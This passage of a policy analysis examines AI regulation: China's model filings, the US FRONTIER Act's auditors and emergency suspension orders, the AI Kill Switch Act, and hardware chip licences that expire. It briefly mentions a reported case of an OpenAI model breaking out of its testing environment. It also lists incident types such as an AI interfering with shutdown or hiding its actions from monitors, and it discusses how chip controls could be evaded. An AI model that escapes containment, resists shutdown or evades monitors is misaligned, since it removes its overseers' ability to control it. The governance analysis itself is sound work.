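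Officials can keep a service off the market by declining to complete its filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes a list of services that have completed theirs, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024. Under Article 21, regulators can warn a provider, order it to correct a fault, and suspend the service if it refuses or the breach is serious. Separate rules on recommendation algorithms let them cancel a filing that a company obtained with false information. A company that uses a model only internally is exempt, so the system mainly controls what the public can read and does little to limit what a laboratory can build. China has published its rules, its test and its list of approved services, while the American government had published none of these for its own system by November 2026. Even so, much of China's test is about political content. To prevent that kind of misuse,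 a licensing law also has to limit what officials may test for. The American order of June partly does this by confining the government's assessment to cyber capabilities, but Conner fears that officials could secretly add demands about content as a condition of release.

### A power to block with rules attached

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay days before the letter arrived. His version included assessments of the models by outside experts and protections against political favouritism. Anthropic has an interest in more predictable rules, but the essay shows that it held this position before it received the letter.

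Rozenshtein, who found the department's legal authority plausible, also wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Conner would give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, provided the government discloses its use, courts can review it, and perhaps Congress can override it. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would put a time limit on emergency orders.

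A hostile administration could still abuse such a power, and having to state reasons might slow an honest one by a few hours in an emergency. Officials had that much time in June, when they first called for the models' removal at 1 p.m. or earlier and the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

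## The FRONTIER Act: licensed auditors and emergency orders that expire

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model in an emergency. The Secretary would have to give reasons, hear the developer's response and justify the order again every 90 days. The bill would also create a licence for the auditors who judge developers' safety measures, but not for the developers themselves. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it in the week when, according to a release from Trahan's office, an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment.

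### What the auditors do

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, puts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
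| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the safety measures are good enough |

Registration is the closest the bill comes to a licence for developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But officials cannot refuse a complete statement, and the fine for not having one is only $10,000 a day.

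The licensed auditors are called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO can see a developer's unredacted records and systems and talk to its staff. At least every six months, it reports simultaneously to the developer and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the developer can't negotiate changes before the government sees the report. The IVO lists weaknesses and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the IVO learns something that overturns an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within a week.

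The bill does not clearly require a developer to make the corrections its auditor recommends, or to keep a model off the market while the auditor considers it unsafe. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but that clause is in a list of rules for auditors and may not bind developers. A developer that ignored its auditor would still have to publish a redacted copy of the report, which could count against it in a later lawsuit.

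### Getting and losing the licence

An applicant for a licence must submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrections, how it will keep up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses are acceptably safe. Current tests are so poor that an honest official might struggle to make the second finding about any applicant. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the first licence is granted, so it would never take effect if no applicant qualified.

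The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on finding that:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- models it verified are not, or were not, acceptably safeguarded;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete; or
- it has failed to comply with its obligations under the bill's section on verification.

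As an exception, an IVO that approved inadequately safeguarded models keeps its licence if it can show that it identified the weakness in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them.

The last ground in the list is very broad. It does not require the failure to be serious, so an IVO could in theory lose its licence for sending a report a day late. But the bill leaves in place the general federal rule on revoking licences, so an IVO would normally get a warning and a chance to comply first. That would help an IVO that sent a report late, but not one whose approval had already proved wrong.

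### Whether a licensed auditor will be honest

The developer chooses its IVO, so an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client, and there are only a handful of very large developers to work for. Daniel King, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, thinks the risk of losing the licence will counteract this incentive to be lenient. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which would instead let auditors certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that these auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price".

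The threat of revocation gives an IVO a reason to be strict, but it can make the IVO too strict. Suppose an IVO's licence is worth $200 million in future profit. The IVO weighs the risk of losing the licence over a bad approval against the business it would lose by writing an unfavourable report.

| Business the IVO expects to lose by objecting | Chance that officials discover a bad approval and revoke | The IVO approves if it puts the chance of inadequate safeguards below |
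|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 10% | 75% |
| $15 million | 50% | 15% |
| $2 million | 50% | 2% |

An auditor that reported whatever it thought more likely would approve a developer whenever it put the chance that the developer was unsafe below 50%. The IVO instead approves developers it thinks are probably unsafe when officials rarely discover mistakes, and objects to developers that are probably safe when officials often discover them. The bill punishes unjustified approval much more directly than a false alarm, so there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out and leave an honest opinion.

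The exception for auditors that gave a warning gives IVOs more reason to be overly cautious. An IVO protects itself best by listing every weakness it can imagine, with a correction for each, so that its report covers whatever later goes wrong. Officials would then have trouble picking out the serious warnings. Still, because an IVO cannot block a release, its false alarms would do less harm to society than a licensing agency's wrongful refusals.

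A field experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better remedy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that when factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution.

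The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their auditors, but the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. If officials did this often, they could catch a bad approval before a disaster exposed it. Their checks would be harder than those of the researchers in Gujarat, who could measure pollution directly with a probe in a chimney.

Officials have few ways to punish a bad auditor apart from revoking its licence. The bill's fines for breaches of the verification rules apply only to developers. IVOs are also immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that an auditor's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity has a practical justification, since a small auditing firm could never pay for a catastrophe and might not find insurance.

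Revoking an auditor's licence would be easier than revoking a developer's, because customers would keep their AI models. But if only three firms have the skills to do the audits, closing one would make the government reluctant to close another, as it was after Arthur Andersen collapsed. Under the bill, GAO would report to Congress each year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they seem.

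### Benefits that must outweigh catastrophic risk

An IVO assesses whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test is close to the expected-value comparison made earlier between licences and bans. It is very different from the standard for nuclear reactors, where the NRC gives little weight to the value of the electricity.

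Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the Act lists, such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Job losses and other gradual harms do not count.

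On the simplest reading, a model passes if

b × B > c × C

where B is the size of the benefits, b is the chance of getting them, C is the size of the catastrophe and c is its probability. If a model has an 80% chance of bringing $50 billion of benefits, its expected benefit is $40 billion. It could then have up to a 4% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and still pass. If the disaster would kill ten million people, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, C is $100 trillion and the permitted chance falls to 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

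The test therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. This is defensible, but because the test compares only totals, a developer can also pass it without taking cheap precautions. Suppose a model's expected benefit is $40 billion, its expected harm is $30 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would cut that harm to $5 billion. The model passes without the safeguard because its benefit already exceeds its harm. A better rule would also require any safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs.

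The permitted chance of disaster also depends on what the benefits are compared with. If customers could get $36 billion of that $40 billion from models already on the market, the new model adds only $4 billion, and the permitted chance falls by nine-tenths. The bill does not specify a comparison, and a developer would prefer to count the whole $40 billion.

The developer judges first, when it writes its framework, and the IVO then assesses the result. The Under Secretary judges indirectly, by licensing the IVO or revoking its licence, and can take advice from expert panels on particular dangers. To judge the risk, they would need studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, attempts to break its safeguards, records of near misses and checks on the security of its weights. To judge the benefits, they would need data on what people use the model for, what they would have used instead,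 and how much they gain. Most of this evidence belongs to the developer, which has a strong incentive to be optimistic.

Even with full access, nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster precisely. In the example with ten million deaths, an auditor who estimates it at 0.01% should approve the model and one who estimates it at 0.1% should object, and both could defend their figures. An Under Secretary who revokes a licence over a bad approval would therefore have to rely on something easier to prove, such as a test the auditor skipped. If a catastrophe happened, I doubt any official would accept that the safeguards had been adequate and the auditor merely unlucky.

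### The emergency power

If an IVO decides that a model is inadequately safeguarded and poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral. An emergency order can suspend or restrict the development of a model, its deployment or its internal use, in whole or in part, and can be limited to particular users or purposes. It works in these steps:

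1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to correct the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
2. The order must describe the source of the danger, any correction that would remove it, and the criteria for lifting the order.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the government has to show the developer the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
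4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the stated criteria or the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

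Because the orders expire, the developer gets its model back if the Secretary does nothing, which reverses the usual effect of delay in licensing. The burden of proof is also reversed. However, the bill sets no limit on renewals. A provisional order and a single final order could together last 135 days, about three-quarters of the six months for which a frontier model might stay ahead.

Compared with the export letter of June 2026, the order would give a developer reasons, a route back to the market and a hearing, although the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary had used a provisional order to impose the 18-day controls on Anthropic's models, they could have ended before any court could consider whether the evidence justified them. A federal court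 in Washington could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and would have to act quickly.

The trigger may also be wider than it sounds. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model could qualify because the chance of disaster exists today, even if any disaster is years away. The Secretary also does not have to weigh the model's benefits, so officials could suspend a model that had passed the auditor's test.

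Violating an order carries a civil fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. Each day of suspension cost the hypothetical developer in the discussion of deterrence more than three times that, so a fine for a single continuing violation would cost it less than obeying. Two other provisions give it much stronger reasons to comply. A court must issue an injunction once a violation is proved, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

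The bill would make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to get round this by giving a different reason, such as the risk of foreign military use that it cited in June.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has proposed a different emergency power in the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. This would address a practical gap in the FRONTIER Act, because a developer that can only switch a model off for everyone cannot comply with an order to restrict it to some users.

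| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None |
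| Review | Hearing decision within 30 days; a court only after a final order | Reconsideration within five days; appeals court on a petition filed within 60 days |
| Highest daily fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation | $20 million |
| Prison | Up to ten years | None specified |

The incidents in Lieu's bill include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. An incident also occurs, even without harm, if a system interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The last category could cover an AI agent that ignores an instruction while doing something important, which is not rare. The main safeguard against overreaction is that the government's response must be proportionate.

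The bill does not count incidents during structured testing, which it defines as taking place in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue over whether an incident counts if a system escapes from a test. The bill also appears not to cover models that a developer uses only internally, because it applies to companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

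### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act's duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic reported that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The bill would not require transparency reports for such models, and emergency orders generally could not cover them. If Fable 5 was one of them, the bill would not have let the Secretary issue an emergency order against it in June. Officials could still have used export controls, because the bill's ban on restricting models by other means protects only those above the threshold.

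Better training methods will make this worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and fewer than 3 × 10^24 the year after.

Officials could not respond by lowering the threshold, because the bill only lets the Under Secretary "increase" it by regulation, and the review every two years considers only whether an increase is warranted. A nearby clause tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, but if that requires a number below 10^26, Congress would have to pass another law. King, who otherwise admires the bill, wants officials to be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it, and would also cover any model that scores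 high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Lieu's bill covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million to rent. At the chip price and speed assumed earlier for a start-up's training run, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, so the bill's threshold is currently a little lower than the FRONTIER Act's. The number of operations allowed below the threshold will rise as computing gets cheaper, but officials would have to update the definition every year and could lower it.

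King also objects that a company counts as a very large developer only if it meets both financial tests. A company that had spent $20 billion on research without selling anything would not be subject to the licensed auditors, although its models might be as dangerous as anyone's. He would make either test sufficient.

### State laws and the federal override

Three states already have laws on frontier models, and these rely mainly on reports and fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028,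 a first for any state according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A $1 million fine is far less than the $2.5 billion needed to deter the hypothetical developer from skipping a safety test. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines are up to $1 million per day, so a single violation would have to continue for almost seven years to reach $2.5 billion. The state laws' reporting requirements and whistleblower protections may do more good than their fines, because they make violations easier to detect.

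The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether "new" exempts existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, so developers would surely argue that the clause covers existing laws too. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and sue for the federal fines.

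The override has no delayed start. If it stopped California from enforcing SB 53 on the day the bill became law, developers would have up to a year before they had to publish a framework under federal rules. The bill also bars states from requiring developers to get approval to train or release a model, where the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. So no state could license frontier developers for that purpose, and the federal government would not do so either.

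According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the purpose is a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. That would benefit companies that would otherwise write several versions of the same report. The argument is weaker for audits and licences, since a state might want stricter ones because it thinks the federal ones are too weak.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against it, and the Institute for Law & AI said Congress should not pass it without a narrower override and stronger federal powers. The sponsors narrowed the override but dropped the three-year limit. Bullock, who works at the institute, nevertheless called the new version "by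 far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The second objection is mostly right. Any member of the public, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident confidentially, but a developer can violate its own safety framework for months without causing such an incident. The bill also doesn't protect employees from being fired for reporting.

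Congress has passed neither Lieu's bill nor the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 other AI measures or packages over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. The same day, three other House members announced a possible competitor (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the FRONTIER Act will probably lapse in January, and reintroducing it would give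 the sponsors a chance to let the compute threshold fall.

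## AI chips that stop working without a renewed licence

A developer that received an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could leave its model running and risk fines and prison. Every legal order depends on the recipient choosing to obey, as Philadelphia Electric did when it shut its reactor in 1987 and Anthropic did when it switched off two models in 2026. Offline licensing would build the limit into the hardware, so that an AI chip worked fully only while it held an unexpired digital licence. If the regulator stopped issuing licences, the chip would stop working when its current one expired, whatever its owner wanted.

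### How a chip checks its licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that needs only new firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. The licence is a small file that names one chip, carries its own serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The firmware contains a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The chip then goes through these steps:

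1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. These checks stop an owner from forging a licence, sharing it among chips or using it twice.
3. It permanently records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and begins work.
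4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, enough to run an Nvidia H100 for about a week. The scheme is "offline" because the chip never has to connect to the regulator. An owner can instead email the regulator a list of its chips and load the licence files it gets back.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other things a chip could count, including arithmetic operations, data transfers and energy. It also mentions a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock some functions of Intel's hardware. A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND Corporation design in which an unlicensed chip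 falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a ten-month training run would take more than 80 years.

The chip stops when its licence expires, so nobody has to send it a signal to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this kind of licence an operating licence and argue that expiry is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, but blocking new licences would only shut down the owner's own chips. Refusing to renew a licence therefore amounts to revoking it at the end of its term.

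A chip licence makes delay work in the regulator's favour, because the chip stops working unless the licence is renewed. Under a legal order, the activity can continue until the offender obeys or a court makes it obey. Automatic expiry conflicts with the American rule that a licence for a continuing activity lasts until the agency has decided on a timely application for renewal. The chip would stop when its licence ran out, even if its owner was legally entitled to keep using it. Congress would have to change the rule or make the regulator issue temporary licences while it decides. The hardware also does not make the threat of revocation credible by itself, because a regulator that fears the consequences can still renew every time.

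### Nine decisions in one training run

As an illustration, suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and it uses 40% of that speed. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the chips perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

A training run of 10^26 operations takes a little over nine and a half months. With monthly licences, the developer needs one licence to start and nine renewals to finish. The regulator can ask for tests of the half-trained model by the fifth renewal.

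Shorter licences give the developer less time to keep computing after the regulator decides to stop it, but they need more renewals, and each renewal can fail. The table assumes that one renewal in a hundred fails and leaves all the chips idle for a day, at a cost of $2.50 per chip per hour.

| Length of licence | Renewals during the run | Most operations possible after a decision to stop | Expected cost of failed renewals |
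|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9 | 1.04 × 10^25 | $54,000 |
| 7 days | 41 | 2.4 × 10^24 | $246,000 |
| 1 day | 289 | 3.5 × 10^23 | $1.7 million |

The chips for the whole run cost about $174 million, so even daily renewal adds only 1%. If one renewal in ten failed, it would add 10%.

A frontier developer may have far more chips. With 100,000, the same run takes 29 days and finishes before the first monthly licence expires, so the regulator never gets to decide on a renewal. The regulator would have to issue licences lasting about three days to get nine renewal decisions. It therefore needs to know how many chips are working together, but a simple licensed chip counts only its own work. The chip also cannot distinguish training from answering customers' questions. A developer could therefore obtain licences to serve an old model and use them to train a new one, unless inspectors noticed.

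### What engineers would have to build

Petrie's 2024 design relies on a chip that rejects firmware that fails an authenticity check and prevents a return to older versions. The H100 appears to have both features already. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, and that a hardware version could follow in two to four years.

Two years later, Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that secure off-switches and meters still needed research and had no working prototypes. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a determined owner. Ansari repeated an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that the new chips would need another four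 years to spread widely enough. If the work began now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI may speed up the design, but factories still have to make the chips and owners have to replace their old ones.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a sturdier design for future chips, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each one. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and stops it when that block's allowance runs out. The block also generates a new random number for each renewal and accepts only a licence made for that number, so nobody can reuse a licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas finding one flaw is usually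 enough.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, described by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, are more ambitious. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and check everything going in or out. Because it could monitor what the chip was doing, it could require a licence only for certain work, such as training above a compute limit. It could also require regular safety tests during training and block the run if the model became too capable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests adding the processor as a separate piece of silicon in the same package, and having different parties make the processor and the enclosure so that neither has to trust the other completely.

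Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this licensing is feasible. But they say that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years to develop, and that early versions may have to compromise on both. When they wrote, the secure computing mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several chips, but a frontier training run uses many thousands.

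### Congress starts with tracking

American legislators are much closer to requiring companies to track chips than to requiring chips that switch off. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, and that Congress was expected to pass the bill within days. The act gained support after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). This would be an ordinary legal licence, with nothing in the hardware to enforce it.

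Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee approved in March. It gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, to show whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The quoted text does not require a chip to stop working. Periodic audits at the buyer's data centre could count as a chip security mechanism. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive with little or no notice.

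Tracking would still help a licensing system, because it gives the regulator a reason to refuse renewal. The best-developed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signed challenge from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes combining tracking with licensing by withholding authorisation from any diverted batch of chips.

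Chip makers have resisted even requirements to track chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. His account is plausible because in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

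Nvidia firmly opposes off-switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but the security argument is serious. Someone who stole the regulator's key could license every smuggled chip, and destroying all copies of the key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it.

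### Old chips, tampering and false alarms

Data centres already contain millions of AI chips without the feature, and 10,000 of them are enough for the training run in the example. Petrie proposes adding the feature to some of these chips through a firmware update. If the government could not compel owners to install the update, it could make installation a condition of easy approval for future purchases, and the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Old chips fall behind as faster ones arrive, but better algorithms let them do more each year. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of ungoverned chips keeps growing while engineers develop chips with the feature. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could govern only the most compute-intensive part of AI development.

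How secure the chips must be depends on who has them. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who would spend little on an attack and badly want to keep it secret, owners who would spend heavily but still need secrecy, and owners who don't care whether they are discovered. A licensed American developer probably belongs to one of the first two groups, since it has a business to lose and employees who might report it. A hostile government that has seized a shipment of chips belongs to the third. Ansari thinks the realistic standard is hardware that reveals tampering to an inspector, as the seals on nuclear material do, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat. That standard would work well at home, where a broken seal would be an easily detected breach of a licence condition, but it would do little about a government that had already expelled the inspectors.

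Honest owners worry that their chips will halt by mistake. If each chip did so once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have nearly three false halts a day, and one halted chip can interrupt a whole training run because the chips work in step. Developers already handle more frequent interruptions. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, almost eight a day, and restarted from saved copies each time.

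A failure at the licence issuer would be much more serious, because every chip would run out of licences at about the same time. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communications, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a last resort. It also suggests keeping encrypted copies of the keys in several places. Owners could also protect themselves by storing spare licences, but they could then keep computing after the regulator had refused to renew. Petrie's earlier design therefore requires chips to prove that they have used their old licences before the regulator issues more.

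### Who holds the switch

An office that issued the licences for most of a country's AI chips could stop the computers of a bank, a newspaper or an opposition party's supplier by leaving an application unanswered. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary had to threaten Anthropic with penalties, and the company could have kept its models running while it fought him in court. If he had controlled its chip licences, he could have waited for them to expire. If the chips were abroad, the issuer would have the same power over other countries. Ansari considers this political problem, rather than any technical one, the main objection to disabling chips remotely.

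One safeguard is to divide the power among several issuers. Petrie and colleagues discuss licences that any one of a group of governments could sign, and licences that all or most of them would have to sign. If a chip needs k signatures from n issuers, n − k + 1 refusals will stop it, so requiring more signatures makes the chip easier to stop. The table shows this for five issuers, assuming that each independently fails to sign 1% of the time because of an error or outage.

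| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip | Keys a thief needs to forge a licence | Chance of an accidental stop at each renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | About 5% |

Requiring every issuer to sign a licence makes it hard to authorise a dangerous training run, but it also lets any one issuer shut down the chips by refusing. Requiring only one signature prevents any single government from shutting them down, but a single lenient or corrupt issuer can then keep them running. Requiring three of five signatures is a reasonable compromise if the issuers are independent. A country could divide signing authority domestically in the same way, for example by giving keys to a regulator, a court and an auditor that reports to the legislature.

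Petrie and colleagues also propose a baseline of permitted uses, which they compare to a "bill of rights". Chips in small clusters could always run, and so could particular models that the authorities had approved as safe. This would reduce the harm to bystanders. For example, a hospital could keep using an approved model after the regulator had stopped the model's developer from training a new one. But it would be difficult to make users update the baseline, so a loophole in it could be permanent. The authorities might also discover that a model was dangerous only after they had irrevocably approved it.

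### Buyers abroad

Few governments would willingly let their economies depend on chips that the United States could switch off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any, but the episode shows that even the suspicion of an off-switch can cause trouble for a seller. Buyers with a choice may prefer a supplier that doesn't require licences, and the United States would then lose both the sale and control over the buyer's chips.

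For some buyers, the only alternative to licensed chips is having no advanced chips. Petrie argues that manufacturers might accept the licensing feature if it let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that governments would relax existing controls without extremely high confidence in the hardware, but they think the feature could make governments less likely to extend controls to more countries. Buyers currently have few other suppliers, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel make almost all advanced chips. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the licensed chips and bring them into wide use.

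A treaty could remove the incentive to switch suppliers by requiring every manufacturer to include the feature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a pause button, with a national regulator or a treaty body setting the limits on computing. A buyer's government would also trust the system more if it held one of the keys. But if any one signature were enough, that government could license chips smuggled to it, defeating the purpose of an export control. Countries that can make advanced chips could still leave the treaty gradually by producing chips without the feature.

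Within its own borders, a government has simpler tools than chip licences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, notes that a data centre can't train anything without power, and that outsiders can check its electricity use. Cutting power to a whole building would also stop any important non-AI work there, so the report recommends keeping AI and non-AI work apart. Because large data centres are hard to hide or move, a legal licence for their operators, like the one ControlAI proposes, could achieve much of what a chip licence would. Chip licences would add most in places inspectors and police can't easily reach, but the hardware would also face the strongest attacks there.

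### The model that remains

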